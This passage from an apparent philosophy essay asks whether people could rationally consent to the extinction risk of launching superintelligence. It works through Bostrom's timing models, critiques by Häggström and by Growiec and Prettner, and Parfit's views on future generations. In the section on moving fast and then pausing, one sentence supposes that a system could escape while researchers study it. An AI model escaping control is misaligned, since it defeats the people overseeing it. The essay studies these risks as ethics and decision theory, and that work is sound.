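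If we judged what people have reason to accept by the developer's own beliefs, a careless optimist could make her launch permissible by persuading herself that nothing could go wrong. Kiesewetter observes that you can ignore what you would have reason to do if some random person's beliefs were true, and the people at risk might say the same about the developer's beliefs. Her sincerity does not change what they have reason to accept, though it may affect how much we should blame her.

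Nor can we simply use the beliefs of each person at risk. Someone who had never heard of the danger could then consent to it, while someone who was certain of doom because of a film could make any launch wrong. General agreement would not help much if people agreed because of different mistakes. Suppose we count death as a loss of 100. Ann thinks that AI carries a 1% risk of death and would otherwise bring a gain of 5, and Ben thinks that it carries a 20% risk and would otherwise bring a gain of 50. Both would accept it:

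Ann: 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95

Ben: 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 100 = 20

But if Ann is right about the gain and Ben is right about the risk, they have both agreed to a very bad bargain:

0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 100 = −16

Whether people could rationally consent to a risk seems best judged by the evidence available at the time, including the fact that well-informed people disagree. A developer who thinks the risk is 1%, and knows that colleagues with the same information think it is 30%, cannot ignore that disagreement. But a single alarming estimate does not make consent irrational, and it matters only if there is good evidence for it.

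"Available" must also cover evidence that a developer has but the public does not, and evidence that the developer could easily get. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss both possibilities. If Teresa knows that a medicine will harm Bill, she cannot justify using it by saying that his guardian approves, when the guardian does not know this. If she does not know but could find out easily and without sacrifice, she should find out, and she cannot appeal to her ignorance if she fails to. Similarly, a company that keeps worrying test results to itself, or avoids running a cheap test, cannot say that people could rationally have consented on the basis of what was publicly known. Häggström goes further and holds that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. This is plausible when the developers create the risk and know most about it, although proving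 safety may be expensive.

An estimate of 10% may reflect only our ignorance, because a system's design may already determine whether it would kill everyone. Steuwer thinks it can matter whether a risk reflects ignorance or real chance. In *Dust*, a case he takes from Otsuka, the authorities can release a hazard over California that will kill exactly one of forty million people, someone with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this is, but Steuwer thinks that she can object to certain death, not merely to a 1 in 40 million risk. If a truly random roulette wheel selected the victim instead, nobody could make that objection, and he would permit the release. In *Dust*, however, we know that there is a victim, whereas if an AI system's design already settles the matter, either we are all certain to die or we are all safe from it, and we do not know which. We could not find out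 by describing the victims, so we must still go by the evidence.

### Risks that nobody can estimate

Häggström agrees with the sceptics that nobody has a reliable probability of disaster. This does not rule out rational consent. A patient who will otherwise die within a month can rationally try a drug that no one has ever taken, even if her doctors cannot say how likely it is to kill her. She has so little to lose that the risk would be worth taking at almost any probability of death. A healthy person offered the same drug for a mild rash would have decisive reason to refuse it, even without knowing that probability.

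What each of them needs to know is whether the risk is greater than she could accept. Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI her "Faust parameter". Someone who shares his limit of 2% need not decide between Häggström's estimate and Soares's, because both are far above it. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new system. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to die out within 35 releases:

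1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.51.

The difficult case is one in which credible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the limit. Suppose the evidence permits any figure from 1% to 30%, and a woman could rationally accept at most 5%. Since Parfit's test is about what she *could* rationally choose, one reading is that she could rationally consent because she could rationally believe the risk to be 1%. This reading would make a launch easier to justify the less anyone knew about the risk, and would give developers a reason not to study it. On a stricter reading, she could rationally consent only if the evidence ruled out every figure above 5%. Almost any powerful new technology would then fail the test, and perhaps so would the decision to do without it, since nobody can rule out a disaster that the technology would have prevented.

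It would be more reasonable to ask what she could choose given the whole range, with more weight on the better-supported figures. If she had no reason to favour either end, she might treat the risk as roughly 15%, and would then have decisive reason to refuse. If better tests later showed that most of the higher figures were mistaken, she might be able to consent to the same system.

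## What people now alive could gain or lose from superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares in detail what people could gain from superintelligence with what they face without it. He adopts a *person-affecting* view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here those now alive, so his calculations give no weight to future generations. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. His paper therefore bears mainly on whether people have strong enough personal reasons to accept the risk, which is one part of Parfit's question.

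### Surgery or a taxi ride

Bostrom thinks AI development is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. A patient with severe heart disease can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. An operation might kill her, but if it works she will have many more years. Bostrom thinks we are all in her position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it.

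The passengers in Häggström's taxi, by contrast, would lose only five minutes if the driver did not jump the bridge. Surgery is the closer comparison if the alternative is never to build superintelligence and nothing else will cure ageing. If the alternative is to build it some years later, when it is safer, most people would lose only a little time by refusing, so their choice is closer to the taxi passengers'. Neither analogy fits completely. A surgeon operates on one sick person who has agreed to it, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including healthy children.

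### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. He assumes that without superintelligence people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy when

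(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The figure of 40 years comes from subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This is crude, because people who have reached 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. But using 50 years instead lowers the threshold only to 96.4%. The figure of 1,400 years comes from death rates in rich countries, where between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At a constant rate of 0.07%, the average life would last 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. Rates of 0.05% and 0.08% give 2,000 and 1,250 years, and thresholds of 98% and 96.8%.

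The assumptions that a successful launch would give everyone these extra years, and that nothing else would, are more doubtful. Yet weakening them still leaves a high threshold. If a successful launch gave you only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years, and you otherwise lived for 40, you would live for 176 years on average and the threshold would be 77%. If success gave everyone the 1,400 years, but ordinary medical research would give people 200 years anyway, the threshold would be 86%. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives, which makes the threshold one third. At a 10% risk, which Hinton calls not unreasonable, success would have to add only about four and a half years to the average life, since 40/0.9 ≈ 44.4.

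It is hard to reject the gamble by disputing the medical forecasts alone. A critic does better to argue that some extra years are worth less than the ones before them, or that people have reason to care about more than how many years they live.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing returns

Bostrom drops the assumption that all years count equally. He first adds a discount rate of 3%, so that later years count for less. He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, since ten more years seem to matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. As he notes, few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He represents these diminishing returns by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted years to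 the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics.

His formulas imply thresholds for choosing between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. With a constant yearly death rate *m* and 3% discounting, a life is worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) present years, so a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18.2 present years and one of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6.

| Assumptions, each added to the one above | Value of life without a launch | Value of life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking |
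|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 3% yearly discount | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Life becomes twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% |
| Diminishing returns | 8.6 | 22.0 | 61% |

Discounting later years makes the largest difference. One reason to discount them is that in a thousand years you might remember little of your present life and share few of your present concerns. That is a better reason than the mere fact that they come later, which does not obviously make them matter less.

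The adjustment for diminishing returns may be too small. Without discounting, someone whose values fit the power of 0.74 would accept a 40% chance of dying today in order to double her remaining life:

1 − 1/2<sup>0.74</sup> ≈ 0.40.

Many people would refuse at much lower odds. The estimates from health economics presumably concern lives of ordinary length, so we can learn little from them about how much reason anyone has to want a ninth century of life.

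### How long to wait

Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, each year of research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, while one in forty people dies each year from ordinary causes. It is then best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and developers should launch when the risk is down to 18.6%. If it is only 10% to begin with, they should launch immediately. Another year of research would reduce it by one percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die during that year and miss the benefits.

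The 2.5% is far too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate is three times as high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die old. Correcting this reverses the result. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths on average, which is more than the 62 million people who would die during a year's delay. Waiting that year would be better even if we count only life-years and only people now alive.

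The next table gives the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports when research removes 10% of the risk each year. They all assume the inflated death rate, so the brief ones are probably too short.

| Risk if launched today | All years equal | With 3% discount | Life also twice as good | Also diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
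| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. If research halves the risk every year, an initial risk of 50% justifies waiting about four years, after which little danger remains. If research achieves nothing, there is no point in waiting, and without discounting it is best to launch at once even with a 95% risk. A launch at the "best" time can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the last column, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

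### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has yet deployed it, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, and then more slowly. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

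If developers could also shorten the first five years, the best plan in both cases would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would reach the period of rapid safety research sooner, and fewer people would die in the meantime.

He also considers a case where nobody knows the initial risk but developers can test the system during the pause. A dangerous system fails these tests more often than a safe one, so it makes sense to launch sooner after good results than after bad ones. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

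The case for hurrying depends on the assumptions that researchers would make rapid progress once they had the system, and that the system could kill everyone only after it was deployed. If it could escape while people were studying it, the supposedly safest time to learn would be dangerous too, and there would be more reason to do the research beforehand.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push the work towards armies or less scrupulous developers, or turn into a permanent ban. But he accepts that if effective anti-ageing treatments were on the way without superintelligence, it could be right to wait for decades. Critics complain that he treats this possibility as a variation on the model and never estimates how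 likely it is. He has replied that such progress would be a good reason for longer delays, but that it has been slow so far.

### What people care about besides living longer

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper alarming. Much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the vast number of people who might live in the future, but his new calculation ignores them, and he has postponed the one that would include them. Häggström expects Bostrom to reply that he is only working out what one perspective implies, but thinks Bostrom is still responsible for which perspective he chooses to study.

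Häggström also objects that the calculations consider people's well-being but largely ignore their preferences. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks she would dismiss the question as crazy rather than name a percentage. He considers it paternalistic to reply that she misunderstands her own interests, given that the gamble might carry a 95% chance that everyone dies. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

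Other critics point out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world to go on after them. Some people want to live in a world they can understand, and some would not want to live for 1,400 years, perhaps because they think it wrong to pursue immortality.

Bostrom discusses people's concern for others now alive. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but they might prefer an earlier one for hers, so he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. If people want only longer lives for those they love, he is right that this changes little. A child with 70 years ahead of her would also gain 1,400 years from a successful launch, so the threshold for her is still 95%. But a father may care much more that his daughter grows up at all than that she lives for centuries afterwards. And some people now alive may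 want there to be people in the year 3000, a wish that Bostrom's calculations leave out altogether.

Bostrom has replied to some critics that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, so its implications are worth working out, just as he worked out in older papers what follows if future people count. He adds that governments act more as if only their present citizens mattered than as if all possible future people mattered equally. He also says it would be highly misleading to call the 97% an acceptable risk, because the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy up to that point, given its assumptions, and leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits. This is a fair reply about the simple model, but Bostrom writes in his paper's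 abstract that under the more elaborate models "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so it is not surprising that readers thought he was talking about acceptable risks.

One critic pointed out that the simple model cannot distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a lottery that kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the lottery monstrous, but the critic thinks the risk of extinction is even worse, because nobody would be left to carry on. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes. Parfit's test helps explain why the lottery is wrong, since its victims could hardly have sufficient reason to die so that a small minority could live for centuries. Extinction would leave no such minority,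 and the critic's claim that it is worse depends mostly on the value of later generations.

### An economic model that often rejects the gamble

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept for a representative person in order to develop transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than humans. In their model, the person's consumption grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and might grow by 30% a year if the AI is safe, but everyone dies immediately if it is not. With a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% on one assumption about the value of consumption, but only about one in 100,000 on another.

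On the first assumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so there is no limit to how much she can gain from growth. On the second, well-being is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of what she needs to survive, so it can never exceed 1. Growiec and Prettner consider the second assumption realistic. Under this assumption, if the danger keeps increasing as the economy grows, the planner never develops transformative AI. Under the first, oddly, the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity 42 years after AI takes over. Yet even this planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

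The figure of one in 100,000 also depends on how well off people are assumed to be today. The published thresholds fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level. Someone that rich already has almost all the well-being the formula allows, so growth can add almost nothing to it. If people started at ten times the subsistence level, the formula would allow a risk of about 5.5%, which is still below Hinton's 10% but no longer a near-absolute prohibition.

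The limit on well-being explains why one version of the model is much more cautious than the other, but not why the model disagrees with Bostrom's. In his simplest model, life does not improve after a successful launch, and people gain only by avoiding death from old age. The person in Growiec and Prettner's model never ages and consumes forever unless AI kills her, so AI can make her richer but cannot lengthen her life. This makes sense if she represents a family line or humanity, but not if she is one mortal person. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the gamble would look better if AI also reduced mortality, as the economist Charles Jones found in a 2024 paper. The most important assumption is therefore whether success would save people from a death they would otherwise face.

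### When a person could accept the risk for her own sake

We can compare these views without deciding exactly how much extra years are worth. Suppose a successful launch would be *V* times as good for someone as her life without it, and a failed launch would kill her. She would gain on average from accepting a risk *p* of failure if *V* is greater than 1/(1 − *p*). Success must be more than about 1.11 times as good for her as her ordinary prospects to justify a risk of 10%, 1.33 times as good for 25%, and twice as good for 50%. Even someone who thinks 1,400 healthy years could be worth at most two ordinary lives could have sufficient personal reason to accept a risk of nearly 50%. A limit of 2%, like Aaronson's, would be hard to explain by self-interest unless the person expected to gain very little. It makes more sense if she also cares about what extinction would do to everyone else.

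A person therefore has sufficient personal reason to accept a 10% risk if she would probably share in the benefits, could not get them in some safer way, and would find the additional life well worth having. Someone dying of an incurable disease easily meets these conditions. Someone who expects a few rich people to keep the treatments for themselves may not. A person also fails to meet them if she believes that life beyond about seventy adds little of value, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, and expects no great improvement in the years before then. Bostrom thinks this view is plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

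The conditions also fail if the launch might leave her in lasting misery. In all these models, death is the worst that could happen to a person, but critics have pointed out that cruel people could use a superintelligence to do worse. Even a small chance of this could give her a strong reason to refuse.

Many people don't want to live for 1,400 years, but this matters less for Parfit's test because, on his theory, reasons come from what is worth having. Someone might have sufficient reason to accept a long and happy life that does not now attract her. Häggström's remarks about the average person are therefore better evidence that people *would* not consent than that they rationally *could* not. But the survival of a person's children and the continuation of the work she cares about are also worth having, and they give her reasons that a calculation of her own life-years leaves out. If comparisons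 between such goods and extra centuries of life are imprecise, as Parfit thinks comparisons of reasons often are, she could probably rationally consent or refuse, which is enough to satisfy the Consent Principle.

If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, most people now alive would probably have sufficient personal reasons to accept a 10% risk of extinction. They might still have decisive impartial reasons to refuse, since extinction would also prevent every later generation. Their personal reasons change if they can wait. A healthy woman of thirty might accept a treatment with a 10% risk of death to avoid dying at eighty, but she has no such reason to take that risk this year if she could have the same treatment in five years at a risk of 2%.

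## Launching now, waiting or never building: what the test says

On Parfit's theory, someone deciding whether she could rationally accept a risk of extinction has impartial reasons to consider as well as her own life expectancy. One is that extinction would destroy more than the lives of the people it killed.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater loss is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, although the second kills only the remaining 1%. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If 1% of people survived, their descendants might live through all that time.

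Parfit noticed that people with very different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, most of which lies in the future, and one of them, Sidgwick, thought destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. Other people think this sum has little value, but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. Parfit's own example was ethics, which many people had studied systematically without religious assumptions only since about 1960. He thought it was not irrational to have high hopes for its future.

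The size of the loss depends on why survival matters. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts philosophers who value the enormous number of flourishing future lives with others who value humanity itself and think we should conserve it. On the conserving view, extinction would be a very great loss, but we could not calculate it by multiplying by the number of future people. Mogensen also notes that Parfit ended the second volume of *On What Matters* by asking whether the good in the future will outweigh the bad. In the third volume, Parfit was hopeful because he thought people would have more and more power to make life good.

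Someone who thought only of her own prospects would hardly care whether an AI disaster would kill 99% of people or everyone. If the chance of disaster is 20%, her chance of dying in it is 19.8% in the first case and 20% in the second. Any strong reason to treat extinction as a special case must therefore be impartial, or come from her concern for what happens after her death.

### People who will never exist

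If AI killed everyone next year, billions of people who might have been born later would never exist. Their inability to consent would not make a launch wrong under the Consent Principle, because the principle is about how we treat people, and we cannot treat someone in any way if she never exists. She also has no reasons, so she cannot have a decisive reason to refuse. The loss of later generations can make a launch wrong under the principle only if it gives living people decisive reason to refuse.

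People who will exist because of a launch raise a different difficulty. Like Parfit's two energy policies, any major technology affects who will be born. In another of his examples, a country adopts a Risky Policy of storing nuclear waste in a way that will probably cause a catastrophe in a thousand years. Many people will then die young, but their lives are worth living, and they would never have been born under a safer policy. Parfit concludes that the policy is worse for no one, and calls this the *non-identity problem*. He was sure there was an objection to the policy, but could not yet explain it. He even thought it would be better if officials deciding about nuclear energy falsely believed that such a policy would be against the victims' interests, since they would then be more likely to choose rightly.

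An AI system could create the same problem. Suppose it runs the economy well for two centuries, does nothing to lengthen lives, and then kills everyone. Everyone it kills would owe their existence to the launch. Parfit says people in this position would regret dying young but would not regret having been born. In *On What Matters*, he suggests that when people cannot give valid consent at the time, we should try to treat them only in ways they would later endorse. If the victims would endorse the launch because they were glad to exist, the launch doesn't violate the Consent Principle with respect to them.

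Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, object that Parfit counts only reasons about how good an outcome is, either for the person herself or impartially. They think people also have claims on one another that do not depend on outcomes. If a plastic surgeon secretly operates on a sleeping woman, he wrongs her even if she is delighted with her new face. In James Woodward's example, a racist airline refuses to sell someone a ticket for a plane that then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved her life, but the airline still wronged her. So a person can be glad that something happened without giving up her claim against whoever did it. Hurley and Weinberg conclude that the victims of the nuclear waste could be glad to exist and still rightly resent the people who stored it.

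Parfit had replied to Woodward with the case of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. Parfit argued that the surgeon violates no right because we can safely assume that the patient would consent. Hurley and Weinberg answer that this surgeon acts for the patient's sake, while the polluters put their own purposes ahead of their victims' claims.

Hurley and Weinberg seem right that being glad is not the same as waiving a claim. It is harder to say which claim the polluters violated. The airline could have respected its customer by selling her a ticket, but the polluters could have avoided endangering these particular victims only by choosing a policy under which the victims would never have lived. Hurley and Weinberg themselves make a similar point against the philosopher Rahul Kumar, arguing that parents do not expose a child to an *avoidable* risk if the only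 way to avoid it was not to have that child.

Even if this objection succeeds, it covers only people who will exist at some time. The victims of the two-century system could complain that its makers had wronged them, but if a system killed everyone next year, no later people would exist to complain. Hurley and Weinberg's view therefore cannot explain why Parfit's third outcome is so much worse than his second, and they do not claim that it can.

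Asking what people would later endorse is also a poor way to judge a risk of extinction. People would be alive to judge the launch only if it went well, and they would then be glad of it, however reckless it had been. We have to ask instead what people could accept on the evidence available before the launch.

### Launching now or waiting five years

Suppose that launching superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that launching it after five more years of safety research would carry a 5% risk. Suppose also that a 30-year-old woman has a 99.5% chance of living another five years and that an 85-year-old woman has a 59% chance. All these figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the test. Each woman benefits if she is alive for a successful launch.

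| | Launch now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that AI kills everyone | 20% | 5% |
| 30-year-old's chance of benefiting | 80% | 0.995 × 0.95 = 94.5% |
| 85-year-old's chance of benefiting | 80% | 0.59 × 0.95 = 56% |

Waiting is also impartially better. About 310 million people would die of ordinary causes during the five years, at the present rate of 170,000 a day. Even so, on average 7.3 billion of the eight billion people now alive would live to see a successful launch, compared with 6.4 billion if developers launched now. Waiting would raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 95%, which matters much more if Parfit is right about the value of the future.

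The 30-year-old could not rationally consent to a launch now. It would be worse for her and worse impartially, and her only gain would be getting the benefits five years sooner, which is small if they last for centuries. She might have a stronger reason to consent if she loved someone old, such as her grandmother. Her grandmother's chance of benefiting would fall by 24 percentage points during the wait, while her own would rise by only 14.5, and she might care about her grandmother enough to accept the launch. But many young people have no such reason, and under the Consent Principle the launch is wrong if even one of them has decisive reason to refuse it.

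The 85-year-old has a strong personal reason to refuse to wait, but she could also rationally accept waiting. Parfit thinks White could rationally give up her life to save five strangers. By waiting, the 85-year-old would give up about a one-in-four chance of a much longer life, and some 900 million more people could expect to get one. Waiting therefore passes the test and launching now does not. An expected-value calculation also favors waiting.

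In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and that the old and sick are less able to wait for a safer one. Giving priority to people who are worse off, as Parfit's idea of the best outcome allows, therefore favours an earlier launch. But the priority would have to be large to change the result here. In a simplified world where everyone has the prospects of one of these two women, about one person in twelve would have to be like the 85-year-old to produce 310 million deaths in five years. Her loss would then have to count almost seven times as much as an equal loss to a younger person before an immediate launch became better.

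The result could change if five years of research reduced the risk only from 20% to 18%. The 30-year-old's chance of benefiting would still rise slightly, from 80% to 81.6%, but the 85-year-old's would fall to 48.4%. About 6.3 billion people now alive would see a successful launch after the wait, 94 million fewer than if developers launched at once. If only people now alive matter, launching now is impartially better. The 85-year-old then has decisive reason to refuse to wait, since waiting would be worse both for her and for others. The 30-year-old could accept launching now for other people's sake, so only launching now passes the test.

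But waiting would also raise humanity's chance of survival by two percentage points. If later generations matter as much as Parfit believed, this gain outweighs the loss to 94 million people, so waiting is impartially better. The 85-year-old could then accept the wait, but the 30-year-old could not accept the launch, so only waiting passes the test. This reverses the verdict, although neither woman's own prospects have changed. Someone who disagrees with Parfit about the value of the future can apply his test correctly and reach the opposite conclusion.

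### Launching or never building

Now suppose that the only alternative to a launch at a 20% risk is never to build superintelligence. Bostrom's figures suggest that most people alive would have a strong personal reason to accept the launch, because success would have to be only 1.25 times as good for them as their ordinary prospects. Suppose also that humanity would have a 90% chance of a long future without superintelligence and an 80% chance with it, and that the two futures would be equally good. The 90% figure allows for wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that a successful AI system might have prevented.

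If we count future generations, never building has the greater expected value. A ten-percentage-point difference in humanity's chance of survival, multiplied by the 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live on Earth, comes to 10<sup>15</sup> lives. But if the launch fails, these people will never exist, so they cannot refuse consent. If every living person had sufficient personal reason to accept the risk, everyone could rationally consent to it, and the Consent Principle would permit the launch despite its lower expected value.

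This would be an uncomfortable result for Parfit. A generation could gamble away nearly everything he thought valuable to gain longer lives for itself, without treating anyone in a way she could not rationally consent to. He could still say that the launch was wrong for some other reason, since passing the test does not show that an act is right. But then the principle would not help explain what is wrong with causing our own extinction.

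The result requires *everyone* affected to have sufficient personal reason to consent, which is a very demanding condition. Suppose a woman has two days to live, too little time for any new medicine to reach her, and no close friends or relatives who might benefit. The launch would offer her nothing and would give her a 20% chance of losing her two days. Her personal reasons favour refusing, though only slightly, and so do her impartial reasons, so she has decisive reason to refuse. Some of the people who die each day must be in roughly her position. If the Consent Principle applies to them, the launch is wrong.

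It may seem absurd for the fate of superintelligence to depend on someone with so little at stake. We could avoid this by limiting the principle to people whom an act might seriously affect, or by using Parfit's weaker version, on which a person's inability to consent counts strongly against an act without necessarily making it wrong. But similar problems will arise with people who have more to lose. A healthy man may live somewhere the new treatments will never reach, or may expect his government to keep them for its supporters. The launch would threaten decades of his life and probably give him nothing. The principle would be more permissive than expected value only if developers could promise almost everyone a fair share of the benefits, and people had good reason to believe them.

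### Whether the future could outweigh any personal gain

Even if developers could give everyone a strong personal reason to accept the launch, everyone might still have decisive reason to refuse if the loss of the future was bad enough. Parfit thinks impartial reasons are decisive when a stranger's life is at stake and you would suffer only a very slight injury, but he gives no rule for when a larger personal stake becomes too small to justify a loss to others.

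His own method of comparing lives suggests that the future would easily win. Suppose that a woman has reason to give a stranger only one-millionth of the weight that she gives herself, and that possible future people count in the same way as strangers now alive. The lost chance of survival then has the weight of

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.000001 = 10<sup>9</sup>

lives as important to her as her own. Living for 1,400 years instead of 40 multiplies her life by 35. It does not come close to a billion, even if we add an equal gain for each of the other eight billion people alive, because at one-millionth of the weight their gains would be worth only 8,000 times hers.

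This calculation has two difficulties. Parfit used such sums to show that someone *could* rationally sacrifice herself for millions of strangers, but he allowed that perhaps she could also rationally refuse. If she could refuse even when millions of actual people would die, large numbers do not automatically make impartial reasons decisive. The calculation also treats failing to create a person as being as bad as letting one die. A stranger who drowns loses the rest of his life, whereas a person who never exists loses nothing. Parfit believed that we have strong reasons to care about which people will exist and how well they will live, but it does not follow that each missing life gives us as strong a reason to act as each death. People who value humanity as something to conserve would reject the multiplication altogether.

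How much each person would give up seems to matter more than the exact number of future lives. If nobody builds superintelligence, a healthy woman of thirty would lose the chance of many extra centuries, but she could still expect half a century of good life. Plausibly, she could not rationally put humanity's whole future at greater risk to gain more than any human being has ever had. A man dying of cancer at thirty would lose nearly everything by refusing that risk, and it is much less plausible that his impartial reasons are decisive.

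If that is right, the healthy woman has decisive reason to refuse, and one such refusal is enough for the Consent Principle to forbid the launch, even though the dying man could accept it. But if a long enough life could give even her sufficient reason to accept, both the launch and the decision never to build would pass the test. I would not expect people who agree about all the facts to agree about which of these is true, and Parfit's claim that comparisons of reasons are often imprecise makes it harder to show that either side is mistaken.

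### Whether people could accept a ban

A decision never to build superintelligence also affects people, so it must pass the test too. A launch at a 20% risk of extinction would give the man dying of cancer at thirty an 80% chance of a cure, while a permanent ban would leave him to die. If the ban is impartially better, he may be able to accept it, much as White could send the lifeboat to the five. But the five people White would save already exist. If the living would on the whole gain from a launch, the dying man would be giving up his life mainly to make later generations more likely to exist. People sometimes think the survival of something larger than themselves is worth dying for, and on Parfit's view of the future, the man would have sufficient reason to accept the ban.

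It would be harder for him to agree if his young daughter had the cancer. Many parents would think that no gain to people who do not yet exist could give them adequate reason to let a child die. If even one of them is right, the ban fails the test. The launch may also fail, because of people who have nothing to gain from it. If both fail, the Consent Principle implies that developers and governments act wrongly whatever they do.

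The ban also fails if it is not impartially better. On the person-affecting view, a ban's benefits don't make up for the lives that AI would have saved, so the dying man has decisive reason to refuse it. The ban also fails if humanity is more likely to die out without superintelligence than with it. If the chance of a long future without AI were 70% instead of 90%, a launch with a 20% risk of extinction would be better for both him and later generations.

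A permanent ban looks even worse if people could wait and build the technology later. Suppose research could eventually bring the risk down to 1%. Waiting would then be impartially better than the ban, unless superintelligence would add almost nothing to humanity's future. Children now alive would probably live to benefit, and they would have decisive reason to refuse the ban. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

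### How a delay could become permanent

Bostrom warns that a pause might turn into a ban without anyone choosing one. He compares this to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. This could happen even if nobody were inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always prefer to wait, and a new group will replace them before they are old.

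The Consent Principle would not support waiting forever in this way, as long as safety research eventually slows down. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the danger of launching against the danger that humanity dies out from other causes while it waits. The best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the yearly risk from those other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year and research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, developers should wait until the AI risk is about 1%. If the AI risk is 5% after the first five years, reaching 1% will take roughly fifteen more years.

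Most people now alive would gain from an earlier launch than this. Suppose the risk is 5% and waiting another year would reduce it to 4.5%. Almost 0.8% of people would die during that year, so the average person's chance of benefiting would fall from 95% to about 94.7%. But for a child with a 0.05% chance of dying that year, it would rise to about 95.5%, and humanity's chance of survival would rise to 95.4%. If later generations matter enough, the child would have decisive reason to refuse an immediate launch. Once the AI risk has fallen to 1%, further delay would be impartially worse, and the old and the ill would have decisive reason to refuse the delay.

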